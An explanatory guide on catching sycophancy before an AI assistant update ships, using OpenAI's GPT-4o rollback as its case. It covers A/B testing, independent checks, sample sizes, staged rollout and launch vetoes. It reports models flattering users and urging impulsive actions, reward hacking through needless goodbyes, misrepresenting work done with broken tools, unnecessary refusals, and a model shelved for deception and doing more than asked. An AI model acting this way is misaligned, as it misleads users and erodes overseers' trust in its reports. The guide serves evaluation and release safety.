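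The company also ran safety tests that could block a launch, but these mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. It used its tests for hallucination and deception more to track progress than to stop a release.

A few experts were uneasy about an OpenAI model that had good results. OpenAI launched it because of the positive signals from users, and later described the decision as "the wrong call".

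OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. By Sunday, the company could see that the model was validating users' doubts, fuelling their anger and urging impulsive actions, as well as complimenting them. Late that night, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

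In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first account, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction. A few days later, it committed to adding sycophancy tests to its release process and to blocking launches over issues such as deception, reliability or personality, even when A/B tests looked good. It also said it would sometimes let volunteers try a model early and would announce even subtle updates, along with their known limitations.

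### Why an approval test misses approval-seeking

Suppose the recipe assistant's team tests two possible updates. One gives better recipes and the other gives more praise.

| Per 1,000 replies | Old version | Better recipes | More praise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Thumbs-up | 40 | 50 | 50 |
| Recipes that turn out well | 700 | 750 | 700 |

An A/B test that counts thumbs-up shows the same 25% improvement for both updates. Adding more users makes the team more certain that approval rose, but doesn't explain why it rose.

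Meta's test of its chatbot had the same weakness. The version that received the most heart reactions also showed the clearest reward hacking, in the form of needless goodbyes. A team that chose a version by heart reactions alone would have released that one.

An approval test can also reject a better model. People rated Naveed and Fain's accuracy-first assistant lower than the default, so it would have failed such a test.

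OpenAI's A/B tests also look at side-by-side choices and patterns of use. These add information, but people may prefer the more flattering of two replies and may return more often to a model that flatters them.

The random assignment is still valid, so the team can use the same experiment to detect sycophancy by having someone other than the user judge a random sample of replies from each group.

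### Checks that don't rely on approval

The checks below measure different things, so a team needs several of them.

| Check | How to run it | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Factual accuracy | Compare the claims in replies to typical requests with reliable sources | The person or model checking the claims makes mistakes |
| Agreement with false claims | Ask a question with and without a user's wrong opinion, and count how often the answer changes | A model that contradicts everyone will pass, so some test users must be right |
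| Refusals | Send harmful requests along with harmless ones that look similar | People disagree about borderline requests |
| Task success | Run the code, or compare what the assistant says it did with the tool's records | Many tasks have no automatic test of success |
| Ratings after the outcome is known | Ask again after the user has cooked the meal or used the code | Fewer people answer, and some forget the original reply |

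OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes using an AI grader with web access to check the factual accuracy of replies to prompts that resembled real ChatGPT traffic. People agreed with the grader on 75% of claims, and OpenAI inspected the disagreements and found that the grader tended to catch more errors than people did. By this measure, GPT-5's standard model gave 44% fewer replies with a major factual error than GPT-4o did.

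Feedback is a poor substitute for this check. Han and colleagues found that users often give hearts to factual answers they believe are correct, but the classifier trained on those hearts was bad at telling factual replies from non-factual ones.

Task tests can reveal the kind of false success that simulated users rewarded in the booking experiment. OpenAI deliberately broke each model's browsing tools, or removed the image a question was about, and counted replies that misrepresented what the model had done or how it had reasoned. With broken tools, the older reasoning model o3 did this 61% of the time and GPT-5's reasoning model 11%. With missing images, the rates were 87% and 9%. OpenAI had trained the newer model on impossible tasks, rewarding it for admitting it couldn't do them.

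An update needs testing for both unsafe answers and unnecessary refusals, because a model can avoid every unsafe answer by refusing everything. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra handled unsafe requests more safely than its predecessor and made fewer unnecessary refusals.

Later ratings come closest of these checks to measuring what users want. Suppose 80% of users approve of the old version's recipes immediately and 70% still do after cooking them. For the new version, the figures are 85% and 62%. The new version gets better immediate ratings but worse ratings after cooking. The team should randomly choose which users to ask again, regardless of their first rating, and check that similar shares of both groups answer.

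Averages over all topics can hide sycophancy where it matters most. Willison quotes an Anthropic analysis of conversations in which people asked Claude for personal guidance. The analysis used an automatic classifier to assess whether Claude was willing to push back, kept its position when challenged, and gave praise in proportion to merit. It found sycophancy in 9% of these conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. A test set of mainly coding questions would miss most of this sycophancy.

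### What OpenAI has published since

For GPT-5, released in August 2025, OpenAI scored replies for sycophancy and used the score as a reward in training. It then published two comparisons with the latest GPT-4o.

| Measure | GPT-4o | GPT-5, standard | GPT-5, reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sycophancy score on fixed conversations | 0.145 | 0.052 | 0.040 |
| Change in sycophancy in early A/B tests, free users | — | −69% | — |
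| Change in sycophancy in early A/B tests, paid users | — | −75% | — |

The A/B results are more useful because they come from a random sample of replies to real users. But the section on sycophancy doesn't state whether the grader used for testing was separate from the one used for training. If the same grader was used for both, some of the improvement could come from the model learning what that grader overlooks. A team can guard against this by reserving one grader, or a panel of people, for testing.

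In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), OpenAI said it had changed how it uses feedback and was improving its measures of long-term usefulness, but it gave no results. The company also tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, which it regards as a sign that ChatGPT is useful. People may also return because they depend on it, so tracking return visits can't replace asking users whether the advice helped.

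Later documents cover more kinds of behaviour. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 system card* added a test for emotional reliance and compared the August and October 2025 versions of ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) is a separate safety report for an incremental update, and includes a section on how the models perform in cases users had flagged.

OpenAI also cancelled the planned October 2026 release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model was too deceptive and did more than users had asked without checking back, according to Ray (2026) in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, reports that it was also more persistent at completing tasks than before. The case shows that the company will now stop a launch over behaviour even when a model has become more capable,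 though the problem here wasn't sycophancy.

### How many replies a test needs

A team should work out the size of an A/B test before starting it. The significance level, usually 5%, is the chance of finding a difference when there isn't one. Power, usually 80%, is the chance of detecting a real difference of a given size. If the reaction rate is p₁ for the old version and p₂ for the new one, each group needs about

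n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

replies. The 7.84 is (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 comes from the significance level and 0.84 from the power.

| Reaction | Old rate | New rate | Replies needed per group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Heart | 0.1% | 0.128% | 230,000 |
| Heart | 0.1% | 0.11% | 1.6 million |
| Heart | 0.1% | 0.105% | 6.4 million |
| Accepted code suggestion | 30% | 33% | 3,800 |

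Changes in rare reactions take especially long to detect. A test on a product that sends 10,000 replies a day, half from each version, would need almost 11 months to detect a 10% rise in hearts. The product's team would do better to use a more common signal or have people judge a sample of replies.

#### Several replies from one user

The formula assumes that every reaction is independent, but some people give hearts often and others never do. If each user contributes m replies, and the correlation between reactions from the same user is ρ, the variance of the result grows by a factor of

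1 + (m − 1) × ρ

With 20 replies per user and a correlation of only 0.05, the factor is 1 + 19 × 0.05 = 1.95. The test for a 10% rise in hearts then needs about 3.2 million replies (160,000 users) per group instead of 1.6 million.

Heavy users make this worse. If half the users contribute two replies each and the other half contribute 38, the average is still 20, but the factor rises to about 2.8.

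The team can resample its data instead of estimating the correlation. It draws users at random from each group, allowing repeats and keeping all of each user's replies together, until each sample has as many users as the original group. It then recalculates the difference between the versions. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of these differences gives a margin of error that accounts for the similarity between one user's reactions.

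#### What this does to Meta's result

Han and colleagues randomly assigned users to versions of the chatbot, but calculated significance as if the million prompts in each group were independent. With a weight of 0.1 on hearts, the increase was 9.7% (95% confidence interval about 0.7% to 19%, p = 0.034).

That result would no longer be statistically significant if the true variance were about 17% larger than assumed. With 20 prompts per user, a within-user correlation of 0.009 would increase the variance by that much. A correlation of 0.05 would raise the p-value to about 0.13.

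The 28% increase at a weight of 0.3 is much more secure, because the variance would have to be about nine times as large to make it statistically insignificant. So there is good evidence that training on hearts can increase hearts, but weaker evidence that the smaller weight, which did less damage to helpfulness, increased them at all.

### A release procedure

#### Blocking tests

Before any user sees the update, it should pass blocking tests that cover the limits the team set before training, the independent checks above and each known reward hack.

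A test can miss a real decline, so finding no significant decline isn't enough reason to pass a new version. Suppose the old version agrees with 20 of 200 false claims and the new one with 30 of 200. The difference isn't significant (p = 0.13), yet the new version may be 50% more sycophantic. It's safer to set the largest acceptable increase in the agreement rate, such as 2 percentage points, and pass the version only if the whole margin of error around the measured increase is below that limit. If both versions really agree with 10% of false claims, the margin is about 2 points with 1,700 replies from each, so the team will need more replies than that to pass the update reliably.

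#### Staged rollout

The team then releases the version to more users in steps, completing the checks for each step before moving to the next. The shares of users and times below are a starting point for a large product.

| Step | Who gets the new version | Minimum time | What the team looks for |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Staff and volunteers | Several days | Odd behaviour that fixed tests don't cover |
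| 2 | 1% of users | Two days | Technical faults and severe harm |
| 3 | 10% of users | Two weeks | Changes in reactions and in judged samples of replies |
| 4 | 95% of users | Six months | Slow changes, compared with the remaining 5% |

Releasing an update in small steps limits how many people a fault can affect, though even 1% of ChatGPT's roughly 500 million weekly users in April 2025 would have been about five million people. A slower rollout wouldn't necessarily have caught the sycophancy, because the first small group had liked the model. Each step therefore needs checks that don't depend on users' approval.

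A small step can also miss rare failures. If a failure occurs once in 10,000 replies, the team needs to examine about 30,000 replies to have a 95% chance of seeing one. Automatic checks can cover that many, and people can review the replies that the checks flag.

#### A long-term comparison group

The remaining 5% should be a random group of users who keep the old version for several months. This group lets the team separate the update's effects from those of holidays, news or a competitor's launch. Every few weeks, the team can ask both groups whether the assistant's advice worked out, and compare how many people in each still use the assistant.

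For example, detecting a fall in six-month retention from 60% to 59% with 80% power takes about 19,000 people in the comparison group if the other group is much larger. The comparison must include everyone originally assigned to each group. If the team looked only at people who stayed, an update that drove away its unhappiest users would appear to raise satisfaction.

Keeping an old version running costs money, and its users miss out on improvements. Urgent safety fixes should go to users of both the old and new versions, and the team should end the comparison if the old version proves harmful. A company that updates its model every few hours can't keep a separate group of users on each version, but it can keep one group on an old version for a few months and measure the combined effect of all the updates.

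#### Alarms and rollback

The team should set alarms on the independent checks as well as on complaints and technical errors. A sudden jump in approval should also trigger a review.

Frequent checks produce false alarms. A team that checks five measures every day for two weeks makes 70 comparisons. If the comparisons are independent and each has a 5% false-alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm is 97%. Lowering the rate for each comparison to 0.1% reduces that chance to 7% but makes real changes harder to detect. One confirmed case of severe harm should be enough to pause the rollout.

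The team has to keep the old model ready to run and should practise switching back to it. OpenAI could change the system prompt within hours, but it later noted that such changes affect a model's behaviour less than further training does. Prompt changes can still reduce the harm while the full rollback is under way.

Switching back to the previous version doesn't undo what the assistant has already told people. If it reported bookings that never went through, the company still has to find and contact those customers. The team should also keep reactions to the withdrawn version out of later training until someone has reviewed them, or the next model may learn the same behaviour.

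#### Who can veto a launch

At least one person should be able to stop a release even when every number looks good. That person should understand how the model is supposed to behave, hear directly from the expert testers, and have no bonus or target that depends on the launch.

A vague concern about an update should lead to a short investigation, since a permanent veto based on a feeling would also block good updates. Suppose testers feel that a new version is "slightly off". The team can show reviewers both versions' unlabeled replies to 50 prompts and ask which reply to each prompt is more flattering. If the versions were equally flattering, reviewers would choose the new one about 25 times, and would choose it 35 or more times only about 0.3% of the time. A result that high would justify holding the update and adding a sycophancy test.

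If the investigation is inconclusive, the team should delay the update or keep it limited to a small group of users. Anyone who overrules the veto should have to record their reasons and name the result that would make them withdraw the update.
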